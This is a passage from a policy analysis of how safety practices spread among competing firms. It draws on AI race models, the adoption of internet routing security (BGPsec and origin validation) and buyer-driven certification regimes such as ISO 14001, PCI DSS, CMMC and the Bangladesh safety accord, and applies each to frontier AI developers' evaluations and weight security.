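The researchers then made some players permanently careful, starting with the best connected. In a short race with *p_r* at 0.5, caution across the population rose sharply as the hubs became careful, and levelled off soon after the researchers moved on to players with fewer links. In a long race, making only the largest hub careful, one player in a thousand, was usually enough to make everyone else careful.

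This apparently strong support for seeding depends on how the players learn. At a *p_r* of 0.5, a developer beside a careful rival earns 1 by being careful and 1.5 by being careless, so a company that worked out its own interests would not copy the hub's caution. The simulated players copy it because the hub has a high total payoff, but that payoff comes largely from competing in so many races, and copying the hub's caution doesn't give them its connections. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the scale-free networks behaved much like the regular ones.

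The few leading AI developers also don't closely resemble such a network. Six companies that sell to the same customers all compete with one another, so each has five links and none is a hub. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made 10% of the players permanently careful in a fully connected network, this had very little effect on the rest.

The network could better describe the wider industry, in which thousands of smaller companies build on a few developers' models and may copy the leaders simply because they are successful. Such imitation would spread whatever outsiders can see a leader doing, but not necessarily to the leader's closest rivals, which train the most dangerous models.

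### Restraint in the models of 2026

In the race game, developers choose between two levels of care, and in a short race a careful developer has no chance against a careless one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but not certain to, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

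In Gan's main scenario the racing labs each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two slow down, but only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three cut to the same level, it falls to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of what the common rule does. (The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the proportions are more informative than the percentages.)

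In this example, one lab's restraint encourages its rivals to be cautious, but restraint can also make rivals less cautious. When one lab drops back, the others become more likely to win. This gives them a reason to slow down, because they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less of the prize left to gain. But their odds of winning may also become more sensitive to speed, which gives them a reason to accelerate. For small changes from an equal start among *N* labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps regardless of who wins. That threshold is 3 times the value with three labs and 24 times with six. In a field of six, a modest slowdown by one lab would probably make the others speed up unless the winner takes nearly everything.

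A similar effect occurs when all the labs adopt a safety practice. Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%. Because each step forward is now less dangerous, the labs race harder, and capability research rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but the faster race cancels part of the safety gain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. Their measure of the danger from racing is a hazard rate, and what happens depends on where it lies:

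- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and joint restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, joint restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

An early adopter might matter in the middle range, which is wider when a rival's progress hurts more. In one example, the leading firm pauses to let the other catch up. If the other firm is willing to slow down once they are level, both stay safe from then on. If it keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have received by racing throughout. The failed attempt lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a leader that expects failure still has no reason to try, because slowing down doesn't by itself change what the rival intends to do.

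Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that keeps a new model internal can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that within the middle range, provided the danger never rises too high, joint restraint survives only if the rival notices soon enough. An early adopter that wants its rivals to show restraint too therefore has reason to make its internal progress visible and to ask them to do the same.

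Market conditions also affect safety in two other models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race towards artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose by achieving it. Dividing the same resources among more firms in that model also shifts spending from safety to speed. The results are more hopeful in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), where business customers bear some of the cost of an unsafe model, so the provider can charge more for a safer one. Competition among those customers generally increases the provider's investment in safety. Like Rinehart's argument about alignment, this applies only to failures whose costs fall on the customers.

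### Evaluations are easier to copy than security

These models treat safety as one general activity, but dangerous-capability evaluations and the protection of model weights create different incentives. Much of the cost of an evaluation comes from developing it. Suppose that building a set of tests costs 10, running it on each new model costs 4, counting the delay, and testing is worth 6 to the developer each time. The first adopter loses 8 on its first model. A rival that can copy the tests pays only 4 and gains 2, so it adopts them immediately. The first adopter also gains 2 on each later model, so it recovers its loss after four more.

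A developer that delays a release to run evaluations can also lose less business if its rivals run them too. Both effects make evaluations a strategic complement, meaning that each developer's adoption gives the others more reason to adopt, so one adopter may be enough to get the rest to follow. But every developer may wait for another to write the tests.

Copying has limits, though. Developers can't publish every biology task, because some would teach attackers, and the results would be meaningless if a model had trained on the answers. Engineers also have to work out how to get the best performance from each new model. Even with free methods, a developer won't run the tests if doing so is worth less to it than the 4 it costs. A developer with a weaker model can even use a rival's results as a substitute for its own evaluations, arguing that its model adds no new danger.

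With weight security, most of the cost recurs inside each company. A rival can copy the design of a secure network, but it still has to restrict its own staff and accept slower work. What links the developers is the thief's choice of target. Imagine six developers with equally good models and a thief who needs only one. A theft costs the victim 60, and good security stops it. If nobody has good security, each developer has a one-in-six chance of being the victim, so security is worth 10. As others adopt it, the thief has fewer places to go:

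| Other developers already secure | Chance that an unprotected developer is the victim | What security is worth to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 30 |
| 5 | Certain | 60 |

If security costs 11, one early adopter is enough to get the other five developers to adopt. If it costs 25, four have to adopt before the other two follow. Weight security can therefore spread in a cascade too, because each adopter makes the thief more likely to target the rest. But in this example the public gains nothing until the sixth developer adopts, whereas a cascade of evaluations that stops halfway still gets half the models tested.

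The example also assumes that developers know how secure their rivals are, but a company may not realise that it has become the easiest target. If the thief is a state that uses the model against third parties, the developer's own loss may be far below 60, and the most expensive protection might then not be worth its cost even to the last developer without it.

Open-weight models limit how much developers can protect the public by securing their own weights. Attackers do not need to steal an ability they can download, so securing a model only keeps them from abilities beyond those of the best open model. British and American government tests of Kimi K3 showed that this gap still exists for hacking, but protecting a given model stops mattering for public safety once an open model catches up with it. A developer that publishes its weights has no reason to guard them after release, however many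 of its rivals guard theirs.

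## Early adopters and secure internet routing: a plan and its results

Internet engineers have faced a problem much like the one facing AI developers. Thousands of competing companies would be safer if they all adopted the same security practice, but the first to adopt it pays for it and gains almost nothing. In 2011 three computer scientists worked out which companies should adopt the practice first and why the rest would follow. That practice was never widely adopted, but a simpler one now covers about two-thirds of the internet's routes.

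### How networks find each other

The internet consists of more than 75,000 networks belonging to telephone companies, cloud providers, universities, banks and others. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). For example, a bank's network announces to its internet provider that it can receive traffic for a block of addresses. The provider adds itself to the announcement and passes it to its neighbours, which do the same, until networks everywhere have at least one path to the bank. A network with several paths usually prefers one through a customer, which pays for the traffic, then one through a partner that exchanges traffic for free, and lastly one through a provider that charges for it. If two paths rank equally, it takes the shorter one.

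BGP doesn't check whether an announcement is true. If a network falsely announces a bank's addresses, part of the internet will send it the bank's traffic. Huston explains in *Why is Securing the Internet's Routing System so hard?* that the network can then discard the traffic, read it, or collect passwords with a copy of the bank's website. Most such incidents seem to be accidents.

The two main defences are origin validation, which checks whether the network at the end of a path has the right to announce those addresses, and path validation, which checks every step of the path. An attacker who falsely claims to be the bank's neighbour passes the origin check but fails the path check. Both defences rely on signed records held by regional registries, the bodies that allocate internet addresses.

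Path validation is much harder to get started. Each network has to sign the announcement before passing it on, so a single network that doesn't take part breaks the chain of signatures. The first adopter pays for new equipment and gets no protection, but the practice becomes more useful with each further adopter. That makes it a strategic complement and a natural candidate for seeding.

### The plan of 2011

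Together with Sharon Goldberg, Gill and Schapira (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, proposed to spread path validation by appealing to revenue instead of security. Their plan had three parts:

1. Adopters use security to break ties. When two paths are equally good on cost and length, they choose the one on which every network has adopted. An internet provider that adopts can then win paid traffic from a rival that hasn't.

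2. Small networks get a cheap version. About 85% of networks are "stubs", which have no customers of their own. They would sign their own announcements without checking anyone else's, which might take only a software update, and their providers would set this up for them.

3. Governments and industry groups concentrate rules or payments on a few well-connected early adopters. A government could, for example, require its own internet providers to go first.

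Tie-breaking turns an adopter's lost business, *L*, into business gained from companies that don't adopt. The AI equivalent would be customers choosing the safer of two models whenever price and quality are equal.

Gill and Schapira tested the plan on a map of about 36,000 networks. In the simulation, providers acted only to increase revenue. Each one adopted if it expected its customer traffic to grow by more than a set percentage (5% in the main simulation), which represented the cost of adoption. The early adopters were five large carriers (Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent) and five content companies (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight).

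Secure routing spread as providers competed for traffic. In one case, two providers offered Sprint equally good paths to the same small customer. The first carried the traffic until the second adopted secure routing in the first round and took that traffic. By the fourth round, the first provider had lost 3% of its original traffic to rivals that had adopted, so it adopted too, and its traffic rose to more than 125% of the original level. This advantage had disappeared by about round 15, when 60% of providers had adopted. Each adoption also completed longer secure paths, which led to new contests further from the early adopters.

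When the process stopped, 85% of networks had adopted and 65% of paths were secure. Few providers had made a lasting profit, with only 8% ending with a gain of more than 5%, but those that never adopted had lost 13% of their traffic on average. Fear of falling behind pushed providers to adopt security, whereas in the race models it makes AI developers less careful.

The outcome depended heavily on cost. With a hurdle below 5%, almost every set of early adopters led to the same 85% adoption, even though security decided as few as 3.5% of routing choices. From 10% upwards, it mattered who went first, and starting with the five largest carriers led to far more adoption than starting with 200 networks picked at random. At 50%, starting with the 200 best-connected carriers still brought in 53% of networks, but 96% of the adopters were stubs with the cheap version and 4% had responded to market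 pressure. The choice of early adopters therefore mattered most at intermediate costs, because at high costs few networks followed their competitors, whoever went first.

About 20% of providers never adopted, even at low cost, because they never had to compete for their customers' traffic. Like agent 10 in Heal and Kunreuther's example, they would have needed a rule or a lasting payment to adopt.

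Some providers could gain by switching security off. In one version of the model, providers earn money only on traffic that reaches them from their customers. After an Indian provider adopted security, Akamai's traffic to 24 small networks took a secure path that reached the provider through the carrier NTT. The provider earned nothing on this traffic because NTT was not its customer. By switching security off, it could bring the traffic back through one of its customers and raise its total paid traffic by 0.5%. That is well below the 5% hurdle, so a real operator might not bother. But at least 10% of providers could have a reason to switch off for at least one destination, and some groups could in theory switch on and off forever. If providers instead earn money on traffic they deliver to customers, no adopter gains by switching off.

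### Why the best seeds are hard to find

Gill and Schapira chose their early adopters by size and connections because they could not compute the best set. There are about 10³⁹ ways to pick ten networks out of 36,000, which is too many to check, and there is probably no shortcut that avoids checking them all.

Goldberg and Liu (2013), in *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, studied a simplified version. Each network adopts once doing so would put it in a connected group of adopters at least as large as its threshold. The task is to find the smallest set of initial adopters that eventually leads every network to adopt. Suppose five networks are in a row, each with a threshold of three. If the first two adopt, the third completes a group of three, and the fourth and fifth follow. If the two at the ends adopt instead, no others follow, because adopting would put each of them in a group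 of at most two.

Goldberg and Liu showed that this task is at least as hard as set cover, a classic problem like choosing the fewest fire stations that can reach every district. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no fast method can guarantee a seed set within any fixed multiple of the smallest one. The multiple it can guarantee must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of networks.

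They also found a method that limits how much longer its list of seeds can be than the ideal one. It looks for an order in which networks adopt one at a time, each next to an earlier adopter, so that the adopters always form a single group. A network with a threshold of 50 can then adopt without help if it comes 50th or later, and must be a seed if it comes earlier. Requiring a single group at most doubles the number of seeds. A computer can quickly solve a version of this problem that allows fractional answers, then round them to an actual list. That list may still be much longer than the ideal one, because the limit also grows with the distance across the network and the number of different thresholds.

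Six frontier AI developers would have only 64 possible seed sets, so anyone who knew the thresholds could check them all by hand. But Goldberg and Liu note that even a government would struggle to learn the thresholds of internet companies, which keep such business information private. The same is probably true of AI developers.

### The network engineers' objections

The plan met resistance from people who ran networks. In September 2011 the engineer Randy Bush attacked it in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, which Gilmore (2011) quoted in full on an operators' mailing list. Bush argued that carrying traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, so providers who try to influence their traffic usually want to shed it, not attract more. He also thought the simulations relied on unrealistic assumptions about how networks choose routes and left out the rise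 of the big content companies. In his view, operators would adopt routing security to prevent theft and disruption, and the main obstacle was that it would give the registries power over their routes.

Goldberg and Schapira replied that many providers do charge by volume and that falling prices were a sign of fierce competition for traffic. They added that other motives, such as security, could only help. They had also run simulations in which five content companies produced up to half of all traffic. They had never claimed to predict how adoption would go in practice.

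The reply answers the complaint about content companies well, but not the one about revenue. If extra traffic loses money for many providers, tie-breaking gives them a reason to stay out, and a simulation that assumes extra traffic makes money cannot show otherwise.

Bush's worry about registries was partly justified. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, reports that some providers refuse the lengthy legal agreement that comes with the North American registry's records, so slightly fewer networks act on those records. In January 2024 a hacker entered Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its records. Other networks then rejected many of the company's genuine routes, and the reach of one of those routes fell below 20%.

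### Little protection along the way

Two of the plan's three designers soon raised a more serious problem in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013), a study of how much protection path validation adds while many networks still lack it. The researchers assumed that origin validation was already in place and that an attacker falsely claimed to be directly connected to the victim. Even without path validation, at least 60% of networks on average sent their traffic to the right place, because the false path tends to look longer than the true one.

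The possible improvement depends on how highly operators rank security when they choose a path. The table gives the upper limits on that improvement, regardless of which networks adopt, along with the preferences of 100 surveyed operators. The remaining operators didn't answer the question.

| How operators rank security | Share of operators who prefer this | Most networks that could avoid the attack | Largest possible gain |
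| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above everything else | 10% | Nearly 100% | About 40 points |
| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Below both cost and path length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The 2011 plan relied on the last of these rankings. It is easier to adopt because it requires the least of operators, but it leaves them open to a downgrade attack. In one example, a web-hosting company has a secure path to Level 3 through a paid provider. The attacker offers a false path through a partner that charges nothing. The company cannot tell that the path is false and switches to it because it is cheaper.

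This also changes which networks should adopt first. In one test, the 13 largest carriers and their stubs adopted, which together make up about 20% of all networks. The share of networks that avoided attacks on these adopters rose by less than 0.2 percentage points under the two more popular rankings. Most networks reach the largest carriers through paid connections, so an attacker can easily offer a cheaper route. Starting with the 13 largest mid-sized providers (Tier 2 networks, which have many customers but also pay providers of their own) raised the share by about 1 percentage point. Lychev and colleagues therefore recommended mid-sized providers as early adopters.

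A gain of 1 point is still tiny. More importantly, the carriers best able to spread the practice were among the least likely to benefit from it early on. Anyone trying to spread a safety practice may have to choose between early adopters that will bring in others and those that will make people safer even if nobody follows.

### BGPsec stalls

BGPsec, the standard for path validation, appeared in 2017. *BGPsec* (2025), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, found no production deployment eight years later. It reported no known support for the standard in hardware routers, and its tests of five software routers found them good enough for experiments but far from ready for real traffic. The cascade proposed in 2011 therefore never had its early adopters, and nobody knows whether it would have worked.

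The technical reason for the failure is that BGPsec needs an unbroken chain of networks that use it. When a signed announcement reaches a network without BGPsec, that network discards the signatures, as APNIC's *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026) explains. The economic reason is that participants in secure routing have to make a sizeable investment and gain little at first, according to *Creating a Secure Underlay for the Internet* (Birge-Lee, Wanner and colleagues, 2022). Huston adds that deploying BGPsec anywhere has little value because it seems unlikely to be deployed everywhere.

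### Origin validation spreads

Origin validation takes two steps. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a record, called a route origin authorisation, that names the network allowed to announce those addresses. Other networks then filter out announcements that contradict the records.

In February 2019 AT&T began to reject contradictory announcements from the networks it exchanged traffic with. Borkenhagen (2019) announced the change in *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers* and urged other networks to follow. AT&T dropped about 5,000 blocks of addresses, and Borkenhagen estimated that roughly half were still reachable by other routes. The change affected little traffic, a couple of gigabits per second nationwide. At first AT&T still accepted such announcements from its paying customers, but it warned them that fewer and fewer networks would do so. Snijders (2019), then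 at the carrier NTT, remarked that steps like this made the benefits of publishing records more tangible.

By April 2024 all but one of the largest carriers, those that pay nobody for transit, were filtering out invalid routes. The average invalid route reached 24% fewer of the monitoring points than at the start of 2022. Madory attributes the limited reach of invalid routes mainly to these carriers. Content companies and consumer internet providers had published records early. In 2022 about a third of routes had records, but they carried just over half of the traffic. By May 2024 more than half of routes had records, and they carried 70% of the traffic.

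Coverage has continued to grow. On 26 July 2026 the carrier Hurricane Electric counted records for 67% of address blocks, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

Far fewer networks filter out invalid routes. In *RScope (or RoVista+)*, Li, Xu and Chung measured 21,827 networks and found that 2,942 were fully protected from invalid routes. Only 1,127 networks did their own filtering, and many of the others were protected by an upstream provider. For example, when Comcast started rejecting a test route, 94 networks lost access to that route at the same moment.

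The protection has gaps. In *Beyond the Next Hop*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) traced traffic towards addresses with invalid announcements. Fewer than 10% of their traces went only towards the invalid source when a legitimate alternative existed, compared with about a quarter when there was none. Some operators may keep invalid announcements to avoid cutting people off, since many are harmless mistakes in the records. An attacker can also defeat origin validation by putting the rightful network at the end of a false path, so the protection that has spread is mainly against accidents.

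In a newer practice meant to close part of this gap, each network publishes a list of its providers so that others can recognise an implausible path without a signature at every step. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with such lists at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier but only about 0.5% of the total. By July 2026, Hurricane Electric put the share at 2.5%. The conventional router makers did not yet support the practice.

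### Why the simpler practice succeeded

Origin validation is useful long before everyone adopts it, because a company that publishes a record gains protection as soon as one large carrier filters routes against it, even if the networks in between do nothing. BGPsec gives no protection until every network on the path takes part. Dangerous-capability evaluations resemble origin validation in this respect, but weight security is closer to BGPsec when a thief needs to steal only one developer's model.

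Adoption also took little work. Gorman (2026) reports in *Routing Security Update* that 98% of the 8,403 organisations signed up for the North American registry's service let the registry run the technical side for them. But signing up is even easier than publishing a record, and about 15% of these organisations have never published one. Counting sign-ups would therefore overstate adoption, just as counting safety frameworks could among AI developers.

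The two steps also reinforced each other, because more records made filtering more useful, and more filtering gave address holders a reason to publish records and correct mistakes in them. Both steps are fairly easy to observe. The records are public, and researchers can detect filtering by announcing a deliberately invalid route and checking which networks it doesn't reach.

The large carriers could block false routes without persuading their customers to filter, because those routes had to pass through the carriers' own equipment. This unusual influence is quite different from tipping, in which early adopters lead others to adopt. An AI developer can't block a rival's unsafe model this way, so it would have to rely much more on others choosing to follow.

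Even with these advantages, voluntary adoption left many routes without records. Seven years after AT&T's announcement, only 4% of China's routes had them. Then the national registry published records for the country's main internet providers, and coverage rose to 81% between April and July 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The increase came from one central body acting for many companies at once, though the example of other countries may have influenced its decision.

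## What buyers have achieved through supply chains in other industries

Like the carriers that blocked false routes, a large buyer doesn't have to wait for others to follow its example. A supplier that wants the contract has to accept the buyer's terms. Such pressure raises *b*, a supplier's own benefit from adopting a practice, even if none of its competitors has adopted it. (The chemical and nuclear industries have relied more on competitors to police one another.)

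### From one contract to a whole industry

The process usually starts with a large company that would suffer from a supplier's failure, such as a faulty part or a stolen database. The company buys only from suppliers that adopt a particular safeguard. Inspecting hundreds of suppliers itself would be expensive, so it accepts a certificate from an outside auditor.

Each supplier then compares the cost of the certificate with what it expects to lose without one. Suppose certification costs $200,000 and has no other use, and the contract is worth $1 million in profit. The supplier will comply only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the buyer will drop it for not having a certificate. If suppliers don't believe the buyer would drop them, they won't get certified, however large its contracts are.

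A supplier that complies may pass the demand on to its own suppliers, because their mistakes could now lose it the contract. It may also show the certificate to other customers, who then begin to ask its rivals for one. The practice can thus reach companies that have never dealt with the first buyer.

### A quality certificate travels with trade

ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for managing quality. An auditor checks that a company has set procedures for its work and follows them. By December 2003 more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries held a certificate.

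Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, examined a common explanation for this spread. According to this explanation, European companies were the first to seek certificates in large numbers, and they then required them of their suppliers, including those abroad. Once exporters in a country had certificates, other companies there followed. Corbett identified four conditions that must all hold for this explanation to be right, and tested them on survey data from more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with certification having spread partly from buyers to suppliers. They don't show how large that part was, and a survey can't fully separate a buyer's demand from other reasons an exporter might want a certificate.

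A comparison with environmental certificates adds some support. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) tracked quality and environmental certificates across 56 countries for nine years. Quality certificates spread mainly between neighbouring countries and trading partners. Trade mattered less for environmental certificates, which spread mainly between neighbours and culturally similar countries. We would expect this difference if buyers cared more about quality. They have reason to, because a supplier's faulty part ends up in the buyer's product, while its pollution stays near the factory.

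### Carmakers ask for an environmental certificate

In 1999 Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler told their suppliers to obtain the environmental certificate ISO 14001 by 2003. A joint letter repeated the deadline, and an industry official warned that missing it could affect future orders. Ford suppliers that missed the deadline stood to lose their preferred status. They could still have sold to Ford without that status, but they would have risked losing current and future business.

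*Greening the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2009) examined which suppliers complied with carmakers' requirement to obtain ISO 14001 certification. An earlier version of the study, *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2007), covers 3,152 plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico that sold directly to carmakers. Only 861 of them, or 27%, were certified by June 2003. Among the U.S. plants, the share rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 8.5%, then 20.5%, then 27.4%.

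Certifications rose as the deadline approached, which suggests that the three carmakers' demand had an effect. But plants that sold to them were not significantly more likely to certify than plants that sold only to other carmakers. Some of those other carmakers were also applying pressure. Toyota favoured certified suppliers, and Nissan helped its suppliers to qualify. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the three carmakers' demand, and it doesn't prove that the demand failed.

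Differences between plants are more informative. Delmas and Montiel estimated these probabilities of having a certificate in 2002:

| Type of plant | Probability | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owned by a company no more than about six years old | 44% | 25% for plants of older companies |
| Makes sub-assemblies such as seats or brake components | 30% | 23% for other plants |
| Both of these, plus a quality certificate, a Japanese parent and a duty to report toxic releases | 66% | 14% for plants with none of the five |

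Sub-assembly plants depended heavily on the carmakers, because much of their machinery could be used only for particular models. Plants with more customers outside the car industry were less likely to certify. New companies had a different reason to certify, which was to have something to show buyers who didn't yet know them. But they owned fewer than 5% of the plants, so even a strong effect on them added little to the total number of certified plants. Plants that had to report toxic releases were already under public scrutiny and had more reason to advertise good behaviour.

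Certification cost from under $50,000 at a small firm to over $200,000 at a large one, not counting any changes to the plant. Many suppliers evidently doubted that they would lose more by ignoring the deadline. Delmas and Montiel suggest that the threatened sanctions may not have been credible enough.

The three carmakers had done better with quality. About 62% of the same plants held QS 9000, the carmakers' own version of the quality standard, and the carmakers had previously punished suppliers that missed a quality requirement. QS 9000 had been around longer, which explains some of the gap. Still, many more of the suppliers complied when the carmakers had a reputation for enforcing their requirements.

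### Payment cards

Security is harder to sell than quality because a buyer can't see it in the product. In 2004 the main card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, combined their rules for protecting card numbers into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard spreads through contracts, first between the network and the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, then between that bank and the merchant. If the merchant falls short, the network can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while small ones mostly fill in a questionnaire.

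At first, few large merchants could show that they complied with the payment card industry's data security standard. In December 2006 Visa offered banks $20 million in incentives and announced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed the following year's deadlines. Visa reported that by the end of 2007 more than three-quarters of its largest American merchants had complied. Visa introduced the incentives and fines together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

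The card networks got companies to adopt yearly security assessments widely, but companies followed the underlying practices much less consistently. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, and within about three months attackers had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. Verizon, whose assessors check companies against the standard, reported in its *2020 Payment Security Report* that only 27.9% of organisations were still fully compliant when it checked them between annual assessments.

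### Defence contracts

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, is a larger and more powerful buyer than any card network. Its contracts require companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. For years, it mostly accepted companies' word that they complied. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to require evidence instead, in stages.

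In Phase I, which began on 10 November 2025, companies still assess themselves, but they have to enter the result in a government database and affirm it every year. Phase II would have brought in outside assessors a year later, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026, leaving only self-assessments and a few government-led checks.

Cost was the main reason. According to Army Technology, the Small Business Administration estimated that some small suppliers would have paid about $593,800 for outside verification. The agency's head said the programme affected more than 100,000 small businesses, GovConWire reported. There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number at around 100, while experts thought the department needed thousands.

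The department then asked the industry for its views and received over 1,100 responses. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that more than half supported the pause. The assessors asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, conceded that the department still had to resolve this. She also argued that a certificate describes a company's security on one day, but attackers keep changing their methods.

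Suspending the audits may save less than the headline figure. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* (2026) describes internal summaries in which contractors complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information to protect. Much of that is the cost of the security itself, which contracts still require, so the companies that save most from the pause are those that would have failed an audit. Hive Systems sells CMMC services and benefits if the programme survives, but the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) also advised clients that the underlying obligations remain.

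It also leaves early adopters in an awkward position. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Defense Companies Accelerate CMMC Level 2 Certifications as DoW Continues Three-Year Rollout* had reported that more and more suppliers were completing the requirements. Any that paid for an outside assessment now compete with rivals that need only grade themselves. Two surveys by security vendors, summarized in Kovacs's *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (2026), suggest that self-grading is becoming less reliable.

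In October the department's task force set out several short- and medium-term remedies, as Federal News Network reported in *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). One was a narrower restart of Phase II, according to Hive Systems, but the department had approved none of them by the end of the month.

### Factory safety after Rana Plaza

Buyers can sometimes enforce safety where the state barely does. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Bangladesh had building and labour laws but enforced them poorly.

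Within weeks of the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement that more than 200 companies eventually joined. Its engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. The brands had to help make repairs affordable. If a factory refused to carry them out, it was expelled and all the member brands had to stop buying from it.

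By 2018, according to the Accord's own figures, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections. Before-and-after figures can't show how much the Accord contributed, because the government and individual brands were also responding to the disaster.

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) provides a cleaner test of one part of such schemes. Boudreau worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel group of 29 mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance actively enforced this requirement in a randomly chosen half of 84 factories.

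Compliance rose in those factories and the committees became more effective. Safety indicators improved slightly, and Boudreau found no sign that wages, employment or productivity suffered. All 84 factories faced the same law and supplied the same group of buyers, so the difference came from somebody checking compliance and following up. The better-managed factories accounted for most of the gains, so poorly run factories may need help as well as pressure.

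### Ratings that show buyers hidden quality

Buyers can't judge how a car will perform in a crash by looking at it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes new models and publishes the results. It can't order carmakers to change anything, but customers can compare its ratings, and carmakers advertise good ones.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a harder crash test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only two of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, earned the top rating. By 2016, the institute counted 97 models that carmakers had structurally changed since the test began, and nearly three-quarters of them earned the top rating after the changes. It later estimated that drivers of the best-rated cars were about 12% less likely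 to die in a frontal crash than drivers of the worst-rated.

One tester with no customers of its own changed the whole car industry within a few years. Its ratings helped every careful carmaker win buyers from careless ones, and no buyer had to organise the others.

But carmakers had redesigned their vehicles for the test. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with top ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. Some manufacturers had visibly strengthened only the side the institute tested, so it began rating both. Dangerous-capability evaluations have the same weakness if an AI developer can train its model on the questions.

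### Passing the audit without changing the factory

Supplier audits are easier to game than crash tests, because the company can prepare for the visit and control what the auditor sees. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, obtained a certificate for good working conditions that was supposed to cover fire safety. About three weeks later, more than 250 workers died in a fire there, many trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

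The political scientist Richard Locke has studied such failures more systematically. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) analysed Nike's audits of over 800 suppliers in 51 countries and concluded that inspections alone had achieved little. Working conditions improved considerably more where Nike also helped suppliers to schedule their work and raise quality. In *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain*, Locke and Romis (2007) compared two Mexican factories with similar audit scores. One paid better, gave workers more say and kept overtime under control, differences that a buyer relying on the scores would have missed.

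Buyers are partly to blame. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), Locke describes brands that changed orders late and pressed for lower prices, then told the same factories to cut overtime. A supplier in that position can lose the contract by delivering late or by failing the audit, and falsifying its records may be the cheapest way to avoid both.

How fully a supplier follows a standard depends on what it expects the buyer to notice. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that all held ISO certificates. The companies chose how fully to comply based on their customers' preferences and monitoring, the sanctions they expected, and their own capabilities. Adopting a practice on paper without changing what the firm does is called symbolic adoption. A buyer that only counted certificates would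 have missed these differences and put companies that complied fully at a disadvantage, since others got the same certificate for less.

### When buyer pressure works

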